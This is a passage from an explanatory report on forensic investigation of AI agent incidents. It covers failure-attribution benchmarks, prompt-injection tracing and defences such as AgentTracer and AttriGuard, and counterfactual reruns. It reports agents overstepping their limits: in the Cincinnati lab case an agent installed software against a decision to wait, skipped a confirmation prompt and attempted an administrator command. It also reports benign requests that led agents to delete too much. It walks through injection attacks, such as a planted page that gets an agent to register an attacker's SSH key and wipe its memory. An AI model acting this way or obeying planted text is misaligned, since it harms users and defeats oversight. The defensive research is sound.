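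Deng and colleagues do much better with DeFA, a system that gives the model a structure by linking each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. DeFA then follows suspected errors back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five shared films instead of the correct six. The table at step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison at step 16 left it out. DeFA therefore traced the error to step 16, as the human annotators had.

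A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs and doesn't depend on annotators' judgement in the same way. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly, introduced an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. Deng and colleagues tested their three models on both benchmarks, using 300 text runs from the new one:

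| Result across three models | Who&When | Who&When Pro (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, reading the whole run at once | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Within three steps, reading the whole run at once | 61–73% | 89–92% |
| Exact step, using DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |
| Type of error, reading the whole run at once | no score | 26–28% |
| Type of error, using DeFA | no score | 34–41% |

The same models took both tests, so most of the rise from 14% to about 70% comes from differences between the tests, not from a year's progress. Natural failures are hard to attribute partly because there may be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and attributes much of the earlier pessimism to benchmarks that accept only one. People also find the task harder as runs get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators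 marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

The high scores on Who&When Pro may also depend on how its creators made the errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs "nearly saturated". But in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 picked the right step in only 56% to 59% of runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, while a simple word-based classifier picked it in all 311. The classifier considered each step by itself, so it could not have detected, for example, that the agent declared a book ready to place when an earlier step had failed to find it. It had learned how the inserted errors were worded. The benchmark's pipeline creates an error by adding an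 instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which evidently affects the agent's wording there.

Models can also pick up such accidents in training. In ALFAgent's runs, the recorded reasoning stops after the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and the models scored almost 100%. When the researchers filled in ordinary reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

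An agent's own mistakes may not leave the same traces. Xu and Gao also looked at AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural ones. A word-based classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error came largely from different tasks, and among comparable tasks the classifier's gap was smaller and statistically uncertain. Still, success on inserted errors alone does not show that a tool can detect malfunctions.

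For an investigator, the last two rows of the table matter most. A model that finds the right step usually can't identify the kind of error, even when it chooses from a fixed list of types such as hallucination or a wrongly specified tool call. Those types describe what the agent did wrong, so even classifying every error correctly wouldn't show whether anyone had caused it deliberately. Chen, Wang and colleagues also point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks record only what the agents produced and omit the inputs and context, which an investigator would want.

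METR used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the record of a real intrusion, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent in the intrusion had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under an innocuous description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second AI reader review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

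METR still thinks it could not have done the work in the time it had without AI readers. The scores within three steps suggest that it is sensible to have a model narrow a run of several hundred steps to a few short stretches, and then have a person read those in full.

### Tracing an output to a passage

Even a complete list of events doesn't show how they are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a log showing that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email. The log doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

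*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked which passage was responsible can be led to cite the wrong one, because it also reads any instructions the attacker planted. The paper's tool, also called AttnTrace, instead uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. An analyst runs the recorded context and the suspicious output through a model, and the tool scores each passage by how much attention it receives from the output.

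A plain average of the attention weights works poorly. Only a few tokens in an influential passage carry much weight, so AttnTrace averages only the highest weights. When several passages push toward the same output, the attention is split among them and each looks less important than it is, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages and averages the results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions with long supporting texts, it traced planted instructions with precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an earlier tool, and took about 10 seconds per case instead of more than 100. If the original model isn't available, the analyst can use an open model, though its attention may differ.

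AttnTrace starts with an output that someone has already judged malicious and finds the passages that contributed most to it. Every output has such passages, and an agent that correctly follows a maintainer's guide also depends heavily on that guide. A high score therefore doesn't show that anything was wrong with the passage that influenced the output.

### How AgentTracer follows a chain of actions

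An incident usually involves several actions, some of which the user wanted. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, built a tool to separate them and find the injection point, the place in the record where planted text first entered the context. (It is unrelated to *AgenTracer*, a tool for failure attribution that learned from runs replayed with changes.)

In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website called RedScalar and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a planted instruction. The agent carries on with the user's task, but between steps it registers an SSH key that the attacker controls, retrieves received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own working memory. An auditor notices only that the memory is gone.

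AgentTracer finds the action in the log that matches that event and goes back to the nearest user request before it, which leaves a short segment to analyse. From this segment it builds a graph of decisions. The starting node is the user's request, and every other node is something that a successful tool call brought in or changed, such as a web page, an email or a file. Each edge is a tool call that runs from whatever the agent based its decision on to what the call produced. AgentTracer uses a language model to extract the basis for each decision from the agent's written reasoning, then matches the decision to a call that actually took place.

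This matters in the example because retrieving emails and clearing memory take no parameters. A tool that linked actions only by the data passing between them could not link these two to the rest of the attack, but the reasoning can supply the link.

AgentTracer next defines the space of authorised actions, which makes explicit what the user permitted. It breaks the request into tasks and assigns each to one of 11 general operations, such as reading, deleting, sending or changing access. A knowledge base then adds the supporting steps each operation normally needs, along with limits on its targets and conditions. For example, if a user asks the agent to send an auditor a summary of a payroll file, the agent may find and read the file but may send only the summary, and only to that auditor.

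Outside material can fill in the details of a task if the user has allowed it. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent may take the payee and the amount from that file, but not new tasks. AgentTracer checks each decision against the authorised tasks for the action, its target and any constraints on it. A decision passes if it violates none of these three for at least one of the tasks.

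In the release example, the download and upload pass. Registering a new key fails because it changes who has access to the account, which the user never requested. The other three actions that the page induced also fail.

AgentTracer then works backward from the cleared memory, following only the edges that failed, until it can find no earlier one. Here the path goes back through the account check, the emails and the key, and ends at the RedScalar page. The tool reports the page as the source, the log line where the page entered the context as the injection point, and the four unauthorised actions as the attack. With this report, an auditor who started by investigating a missing memory knows to revoke the key.

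AgentTracer classifies an event as prompt injection if the path begins in content from outside. If the path begins anywhere else, or if the harmful action was within the user's authorisation and there is no path to follow, the tool does not classify the event as injection and treats a misunderstanding of the task or an error by the agent as possible explanations.

### What the AgentTracer trial measured

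Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 600 attack logs hidden among 1,800 ordinary user requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It found the exact injection point in 94.17% of cases, and 93.56% of the actions it put in the reconstructed attacks belonged there. Given the raw logs for 100 of these attacks, the coding agent Codex found the injection point in 70%.

Both added parts improve accuracy. In another set of 100 attacks, accuracy fell from 91% to 64% when the researchers replaced the authorised actions with a model's direct judgement of each step. It fell to 74% when they linked actions by order in time instead of by the agent's reasoning. The 74% figure gives an idea of the accuracy to expect from products that don't keep the reasoning.

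These are good results for finding the source of a known attack, but all the attack logs came from successful attacks. An investigator with a deleted database doesn't know whether there was an attack, and needs to know how often the tool would report one when there wasn't.

The trial provides only a partial answer. Yao and colleagues took 100 logs with no injection and checked 394 steps against the users' authorisation. AgentTracer marked 38 of them as unauthorised. Manual review found that in 25 of the 38, the agent had gone beyond its task without any attacker. The other 13 were legitimate, which gives the false-positive rate of 3.52% (13 of the 369 legitimate steps).

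The researchers did not run the backward trace on these logs because the logs contained no harmful event to start from. The 3.52% is therefore the rate at which the tool flags a proper step as improper. They did not measure how often it labels a malfunction as an attack.

That missing rate could greatly affect how many of the tool's reports are right. Suppose 10 of 100 incidents are attacks, the rest are malfunctions, and the tool catches every attack. If it also reports an injection in one of every 50 malfunctions, about 10 of its 12 reports will be right. If it does so in one of every five, only 10 of its 28 reports will be right.

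The rate may not be small. Suppose the agent with the diagram fetched the README from a public website, read the maintainer's innocent note about resetting the database, and deleted the database. The user asked only for a diagram, so the deletion is unauthorised. The agent cites the README in its reasoning, so the path begins in outside content. AgentTracer would classify this as prompt injection, just as if an attacker had written the note, because its rule does not depend on who wrote the text or why. The 25 genuine deviations show that agents do exceed their tasks without an attacker, and agents that read web pages and emails will often have outside content to cite when this happens.

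AgentTracer can also make the opposite mistake and treat an attack as a possible misunderstanding. It uses the agent's reasoning to identify the basis for each decision, and that reasoning is less complete about tool outputs than about the user's message. If an agent obeys a planted line but writes that it is acting on the user's request, the tool may trace the action to the user. AgentTracer found 97% of the attacks in its main trial, so this can't have happened often there, but attacks with less obvious text might be missed more often.

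Some attacks begin outside the segment AgentTracer examines. For poisoned memory, Yao and colleagues propose tracing the memory back to the session that created it. They tried this on 45 cases and located the injection point in more than 85%, but they consider the sample too small to draw conclusions from. The tampered Amazon Q extension presents a different problem, because the planted prompt would have appeared where the user's request normally does. AgentTracer depends on attackers being unable to change that request. Given such a transcript, it would presumably treat the attacker's words as the user's and classify the file deletion as authorised.

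## When the text that steered the agent looks harmless

Suppose a tool such as AgentTracer has traced the deletion of the project's database to a line in the README about resetting it before running the tests. An attacker may have planted the line, a maintainer may have written it as a note to a colleague, or it may be left over from a setup guide that was correct three years ago, before the project had any live data. The wording would be the same in each case, so it wouldn't show what the writer intended.

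After outages on its shopping site, Amazon stated that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an old internal wiki. The background is disputed. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. In Amazon's version, a person carried out the advice, but an agent with the right permissions could have acted on it directly. The tool could have given the same advice if someone had altered the wiki on purpose.

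### Injection without an attacker

Chhabra and colleagues call prompt injection unintentional when there is no adversary, and intentional when an adversary creates the harmful instruction, which can spread from one agent to another. Unintentional injection includes badly worded requests and long conversations that gradually shift the agent's behaviour without anyone telling it to change. The two kinds need somewhat different defences, with more emphasis on monitoring and anomaly detection against adversaries, and on handling ambiguity and long contexts in ordinary use.

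An investigator can apply this distinction only after learning why the text was written, because the same text can appear in the same place in either case. Some cases also fit neither category. When Google searched the public web for injections in 2026, it found site owners who had written instructions for AI systems so that summaries of their pages would include useful context. These owners meant to steer the AI, so their injections weren't unintentional, but the owners weren't adversaries either. It is better to ask separately whether the author wrote the text for an agent to follow and whether the author wanted the harm.

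*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati research lab that shows how suspicious an innocent text can look. The head of the lab had asked two agents about a developer tool. The agent that handled daily operations recommended installing it immediately, but a second agent, which reviewed the first one's work, objected. The lab head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the message. About six hours later, the lab head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread praised the tool and included installation commands to copy and paste, but its author had written it for human developers.

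The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The lab head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent said it would proceed "with your approval" and started installing in the same turn. When a confirmation prompt stopped the installation, the agent reran the command with a flag that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried a command that needed administrator rights, but the system rejected it. The lab head noticed after about twelve minutes and told the agent to stop.

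Someone who had only the agent's context might well suspect prompt injection, because a text full of installation commands arrived just before the installations. The lab's records show who forwarded the thread and in what setting, which makes an attack very unlikely, but they don't show that the thread caused the installations. The agent had already recommended the tool, it had instructions both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking, and nothing technical prevented it from installing software. The logs show no comparable installation in the previous two weeks or so, which is some reason to suspect the thread, but two weeks is a short baseline. Cuadros and Maiga call the pattern "ambient persuasion" and present it as a hypothesis. They write that testing it would require varying the content while keeping the rest of the deployment the same. The Cincinnati case is the reverse of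 the README example, where the cause is clear but the intent is not.

### Harm from ordinary requests

Sometimes an agent causes harm even though the user's request is innocent and nothing the agent reads from outside looks suspicious. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such requests by testing computer-use agents, which operate a desktop much as a person does. In one example, a user wants to set up an account with limited remote access, and the agent turns on password logins for the entire machine, which makes it easier to attack.

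The researchers counted a behaviour only if it was unsafe, departed from what the user wanted and arose without any adversary. They left out slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save. They also required the agent to be working toward the harmful outcome, which they judged from its written reasoning when there was any.

Their system, AutoElicit, starts from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a language model proposes harms that could plausibly occur and, for each harm, a slight rewording of the request that would make it more likely. Three models score these proposals, and the system discards any that are unrealistic or ask for the harm outright, leaving 361 as starting points. An agent then carries out the reworded task, and another model checks the run for harm. If it finds none, the system rewords the request and tries again, up to ten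 times.

The table gives the share of starting points from which this search found harm, with GPT-5 doing the rewording.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks in which the agent had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. For Opus, which costs more to run, they used a random sample of 120 starting points. About one in ten of Haiku's starting points led to harm that the evaluating model rated high or critical. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful runs they examined, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

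These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary requests cause harm, because most of the successes came from a deliberate search for wording that would cause it. Between 69% and 86% of them needed further rewording after the first attempt. The researchers also tried 117 human-verified requests three times each on seven agents that weren't used in the search, and 35% to 54% of the requests caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. Rates may differ for the newer models now in use.

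Vague requests to clean up were among the recurring triggers AutoElicit found, because agents deleted more than such a request reasonably covered. A busy user could easily write one by accident, whereas AutoElicit kept its versions because they led to harm, and nobody could tell the two apart from the wording. Wording is therefore only weak evidence of the author's intent, whether the text looks innocent or alarming, as a line about resetting a database might.

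### Paying Alice

An agent often can't do what its user asks without relying on outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't include her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool and makes the payment. The tool output determined which account received the money, but the payment is authorised because the user chose Alice. If an instruction planted in the tool output leads the agent to pay Mallory instead, the output has again determined where the money goes, but the user never agreed to that payment.

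Several defences against prompt injection measure influence. One of them, CausalArmor, removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and estimates how much each one supports the action the agent has proposed. It then compares the two:

score = support from the user's request − support from outside text

A low score means the action depends mostly on outside text, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack. Ahad and colleagues couldn't get the code for this part, so they rebuilt the measure from its published description.

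They then built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding someone to a calendar event. In one version of each case, the user supplies a detail that the action needs, such as Alice's account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplies it. The user's permission, the action and its effect are the same in both versions, so any change in the score must come from where the agent got the detail. The researchers also scored a matching action that the user had not authorised, such as a payment to Mallory.

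All 24 authorised actions looked more like an attack when the detail came from the tool, whether the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B to calculate the score. These are the averages:

| Average change | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the user, when the detail moves to the tool | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Support from the tool, when the detail moves to the tool | +0.75 | +0.48 |
| Score, when the detail moves to the tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
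| Score, when the action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The last row shows that the score responds to a real breach of authorisation, but it responds about twice as strongly to a harmless change in where the account number came from. As the first two rows show, this is because moving the number from the user's request to the tool output reduces the request's support and increases the tool output's, and the score counts both changes. The moved number accounts for 99.7% of the shift with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. When the recipient changes from Alice to Mallory, the agent relies on tool output both before and after, so there is probably less support left to move. The formula doesn't represent the user's permission, so the score registers the breach only to the extent that it changes the balance of influence.

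The harmless change moved the score farther than the breach did in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because a threshold low enough to spare every authorised action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

Constructed cases can't show how common this is in practice, but harmless benchmark tasks suggest that it is ordinary. The user's request was the stronger influence in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary detail. That share fell to 17% when the agent had to look the detail up, and people use agents largely so that they don't have to supply every detail.

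*AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for an agent that treats text an attacker can influence as enough to justify an action. For example, a valid email address in a relevant document can still belong to someone the user never agreed to write to. Investigators can make the reverse mistake and treat an action as illegitimate just because outside text shaped it.

A monitor that reasons about what the text means does better, but only when the outside text agrees with the user's request. Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, in which a model applies explicit rules to the most influential text. In those cases, it flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of the 24 authorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 actions in each group. So a planted instruction elsewhere in the context can make an action look like part of an attack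 even though the agent did what its user wanted.

### Taking away the text's power to command

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the information in outside text from its instructions. If a tool output merely reports Alice's account number, that is information, and an agent should still use it to pay Alice. A planted instruction to pay Mallory usually works only if the agent obeys it. AttriGuard therefore tests whether the agent would propose the same tool call if outside text could inform it but not command it.

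The paper defines the effect of the outside text on a proposed call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent makes the call with the text as it stands, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability once the text has lost its power to command. If both are 90%, the effect is zero. If the probability falls from 90% to 1%, the effect is about 4.5 (in natural logarithms), and the outside text was driving the call. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the step again:

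1. Before the agent's proposed call runs, another model rewrites the tool outputs. It turns structured data into plain sentences and instructions into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
2. The agent chooses its next action again from the rewritten outputs. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same, so that small differences in planning don't accumulate.
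3. AttriGuard compares the two choices. It allows the original call if the agent makes an identical one, and blocks it if the agent doesn't use that tool at all. If the agent uses the same tool with different details, a judging model decides whether the original call fits the user's request.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. They report that without AttriGuard, four standard kinds of injection succeeded in an average of 17% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% with Llama 3.3 70B. With it, none succeeded on either model. The agents generally completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, although Llama completed roughly 20% fewer travel tasks, which involve long sequences of calls. The researchers also simulated attackers who knew how the defence worked and could try 200 versions of their text. These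 attackers succeeded in 6.6% of 61 test cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences in the same test.

Ahad and colleagues instead tested whether AttriGuard treats authorised and unauthorised actions differently when they otherwise match. They ran each of their 24 cases ten times for each kind of action.

| Result of the audit | Authorised | Unauthorised |
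|---|---|---|
| Proposed calls | 240 | 240 |
| Allowed because the rerun produced an identical call | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions less often, by 10.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −36.3 to +14.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the audit doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often. The interval is wide because the calls come from only 24 cases.

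The judging model blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached it, because the rerun had produced exactly the same call. Ahad and colleagues could not establish why the rerun did this.

The audit is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that AttriGuard stops attacks. When Ahad and colleagues let agents run freely on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. But its verdicts are weak evidence in an investigation. When AttriGuard blocks a call, it gives the agent an empty result with a warning about injection, which becomes part of the transcript. A reader could easily take that warning as proof of an attack, but AttriGuard blocked nearly half of the authorised calls in the audit.

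Even a perfect version of this test could not reveal the writer's purpose, because the database deletion would disappear from the rerun whether an attacker or the maintainer wrote the line. He and colleagues also exclude cases in which the user hands the decision over entirely, for example by asking an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. The user has then authorised whatever the list contains, including any item an attacker added. The few simulated attacks that got past AttriGuard were similar. They all aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible step in the user's task.

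### Evidence about the author

To tell a planted line from a colleague's note, investigators have to look beyond the wording and first establish who wrote the text and when. In the Amazon Q case, the public commit records provided the evidence that an outsider was involved. A README usually has a similar history, with an account name and a time for each change. If the line about resetting the database is older than the project's first use of agents, its author is very unlikely to have meant it for one. If the instruction made sense in an earlier version of the project, that would point to an outdated manual. A line that a new account added the day before the deletion and removed the day after would be much harder to explain innocently. Someone other than the account's owner may have made the change, so investigators should also check whether the maintainer's password or token had been stolen.

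It also helps to know whether the text appears elsewhere. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for well-known injection phrases. Most of the matches were harmless, typically research papers or teaching material about prompt injection. Google had its Gemini model judge each passage's apparent purpose and whether it fit the rest of the document, and people then reviewed the results. Investigators can do the same on a smaller scale. An exact match in a popular project template suggests that the maintainer simply copied it. Copies on unrelated sites may come from a campaign or from commercial software. For example, Google found one elaborate attempt, apparently generated by an automated marketing tool, to make AI assistants promote a business. Such copies may also lead investigators to other people whose agents read the same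 text.

Asking who gains works best when the action sends something to someone. A payment to Mallory's account or a new access key for a stranger's computer gives investigators a person to look for, and a maintainer's note would have no reason to contain either. Deletion often has no visible beneficiary. Google found a number of websites with commands that would delete the files of anyone whose AI assistant obeyed them. These, like most of the injections it saw, seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. If an agent obeyed such a command, the loss would be real, but it would be an attack only if the author expected and wanted the command to work.

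Hiding text is better evidence of who was meant to read it than of whether the writer intended harm. Invisible text on a web page was probably meant for machines, since people can't see it. But one of the hidden instructions that Google found was only to change the AI system's tone of voice. In the Amazon Q case, the intruder's build script kept the prompt out of the product until AWS built a release. That is stronger evidence of bad intent than hidden text alone, because it took extra work and had no obvious purpose except to get the instructions to users unnoticed.

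Investigators can ask the author what the text was for, but the author may have reasons to give a flattering answer. The author's actions at the time are usually better evidence. Cuadros, for example, built and operated the Cincinnati system, took part in the incident and co-wrote the account of it, so readers might reasonably want more than a statement that the thread was only for discussion. The lab's logs show that the lab head had agreed hours earlier not to install the tool, and that on noticing the activity, the lab head asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop.

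## Rerunning the agent to test a cause

Even if the commit history shows who wrote the README's line about resetting the database, the agent may have reset it for some other reason. The most direct way to test whether the line caused the deletion is a counterfactual rerun, which restarts the agent from a recorded point with one thing changed to see whether the harmful action still occurs. Here, an investigator would restore the project to its state just before the agent opened the README, remove the line, and let the agent continue.

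One rerun proves very little, because an agent that leaves the database alone with the line removed might also have left it alone with the line in place. Investigators therefore need to know how much the agent's behaviour varies between identical reruns, and how closely the restored starting point matches the original.

### Why the same input can lead to different actions

Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random in line with those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run the same. But some models don't have an adjustable temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request sets the temperature of a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's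 reasoning model accepts the setting, but it has no effect.

The output of a hosted model can vary for the same input even at a temperature of zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explained that a server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. One customer's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is, which can change the token the model produces when two are almost equally probable.

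The company asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

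Small differences can grow as an agent works, because a different command returns different output, which then becomes part of the context. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven configurations of an agent twice each on the same 50 tasks, at a temperature of zero. In six of the seven, the total number of tasks solved changed by only one to three, but between two and seven tasks changed from solved to unsolved and a similar number changed the other way.

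How much an agent's results vary between runs depends heavily on the task. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs, and most of the variation came from a few tasks that depended on timing. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents calling the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. That could matter a great deal after a deletion, since the argument alone may determine whether the agent deletes a discarded test copy or the live database.

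The tools and the model may also have changed since the incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) says that tools read data that other people keep updating, and that an agent may retry a step more or fewer times than before. Providers also update hosted models, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. METR, which couldn't query the main model from the Hugging Face intrusion, wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

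### How close deterministic inference is

Investigators who can run the model on their own server have better options than they had in 2025. Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to give the same output regardless of load. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode as beta, lists the models and hardware on which developers have tested it, and warns that it may reduce performance.

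Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked how well the two modes work. In one test, which resembles a rerun, they had a model generate a response, then gave it the same text back as input and compared the raw scores it assigned to possible next tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in all 384 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, it did so in only 5 or 192 of them, depending on which method it used for part of the calculation. A small difference in scores often won't change the chosen token, but an investigator still can't assume exact replay just because the mode is on. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a machine-checked proof. It is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than ordinary serving.

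Lost throughput helps explain why hosted services don't generally offer this. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request that needed deterministic output could cut a shared server's throughput by 56%. Newer methods reduce the loss, and *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the approach Thinking Machines Lab introduced. But according to *GYROval* (2026), hosted services still give no guarantee, and Anthropic's documentation warns that even at a temperature of zero "results will not be fully deterministic". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) resent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of four pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The test was very small, but the results are what one would expect.

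One rerun wouldn't be enough even if the model were perfectly deterministic. Removing the line from the README gives the model a new input, to which a deterministic model would always respond the same way. A trivial edit elsewhere in the file might have changed the agent's behavior in the same way. To find out what the line does, an investigator needs many runs that differ only by chance.

### Causal Agent Replay

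Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out a method for such experiments. The method treats a recorded run as a causal model, in which each event results from earlier ones:

*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*

Here *s*₀ is the agent's starting context, each *a* is an action by the agent, each *o* is the resulting tool output, and *y* is a score for the outcome from 0 to 1. In the database example, *y* could be 1 if the records are gone and 0 if they are still there.

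An investigator intervenes by changing one part of this sequence and letting the agent make all its later decisions afresh. Shah defines five interventions.

| Intervention | What changes | Use in the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the agent chooses its action again | See how often it would decide to delete |
| Replace the action | The investigator chooses the action | Make the agent ask the user before it goes on |
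| Replace the tool output | The agent receives a different result | Supply a README without the suspect line |
| Edit the context | Earlier messages change | Take out a remembered note about the database |
| Replace the model | Another model takes over | See whether a different model also deletes |

The investigator then runs the agent many times from the changed point to estimate the rate of harm, with a confidence interval. The investigator can compare this rate with the recorded outcome.

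Resampling an early step also resamples the steps after it, which can make an irrelevant step look like a cause. Suppose the agent lists the files at step 1, opens the README at step 2, decides to reset the database at step 3 and deletes it at step 4. It makes this decision 30% of the time and always carries it out. Resampling from step 3 lowers the deletion rate from 100% to 30%, but so does resampling from step 1 or 2, because the agent then makes the step 3 decision again too. The first three steps therefore appear equally important, although only the third matters.

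Shah's solution is to find the point of commitment, the latest step at which choosing again has an effect on the outcome whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example, that is step 3, because choosing again at step 4 always ends in deletion. The rule doesn't identify what prompted the decision, so the investigator would next replace the README returned at step 2. With too few reruns, the rule can also pick too early a step, because the confidence interval is too wide to detect a smaller effect at a later one.

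Some harm happens only if the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the database is deleted only if the agent picks up the live credentials at one step and decides to reset the database at another, and that each mistake happens 30% of the time when its step is resampled. If the investigator resamples the first step and keeps the second mistake as recorded, the deletion rate falls from 100% to 30%, so the first mistake seems to account for 70 percentage points. The same reasoning gives the second mistake 70 points, for an impossible total of 140. If the investigator resamples both steps, the deletion rate is 9%, and keeping the first mistake as recorded raises it by only 21 points, to 30%.

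The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the investigator could fix the steps. For either mistake, this gives

(21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points

and the two shares add up to the 91 points between a run with neither step fixed and a run with both. Long runs have far too many possible orders, so the method tries a random sample of them.

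These proportions match one of Shah's tests, in which the method gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. However, Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases with known answers. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, and Shah puts real tools with side effects out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a first version, and investigators would want a sandbox anyway, because rerunning an agent that deletes databases could destroy live data. But these tests don't show how well the method works on a real incident.

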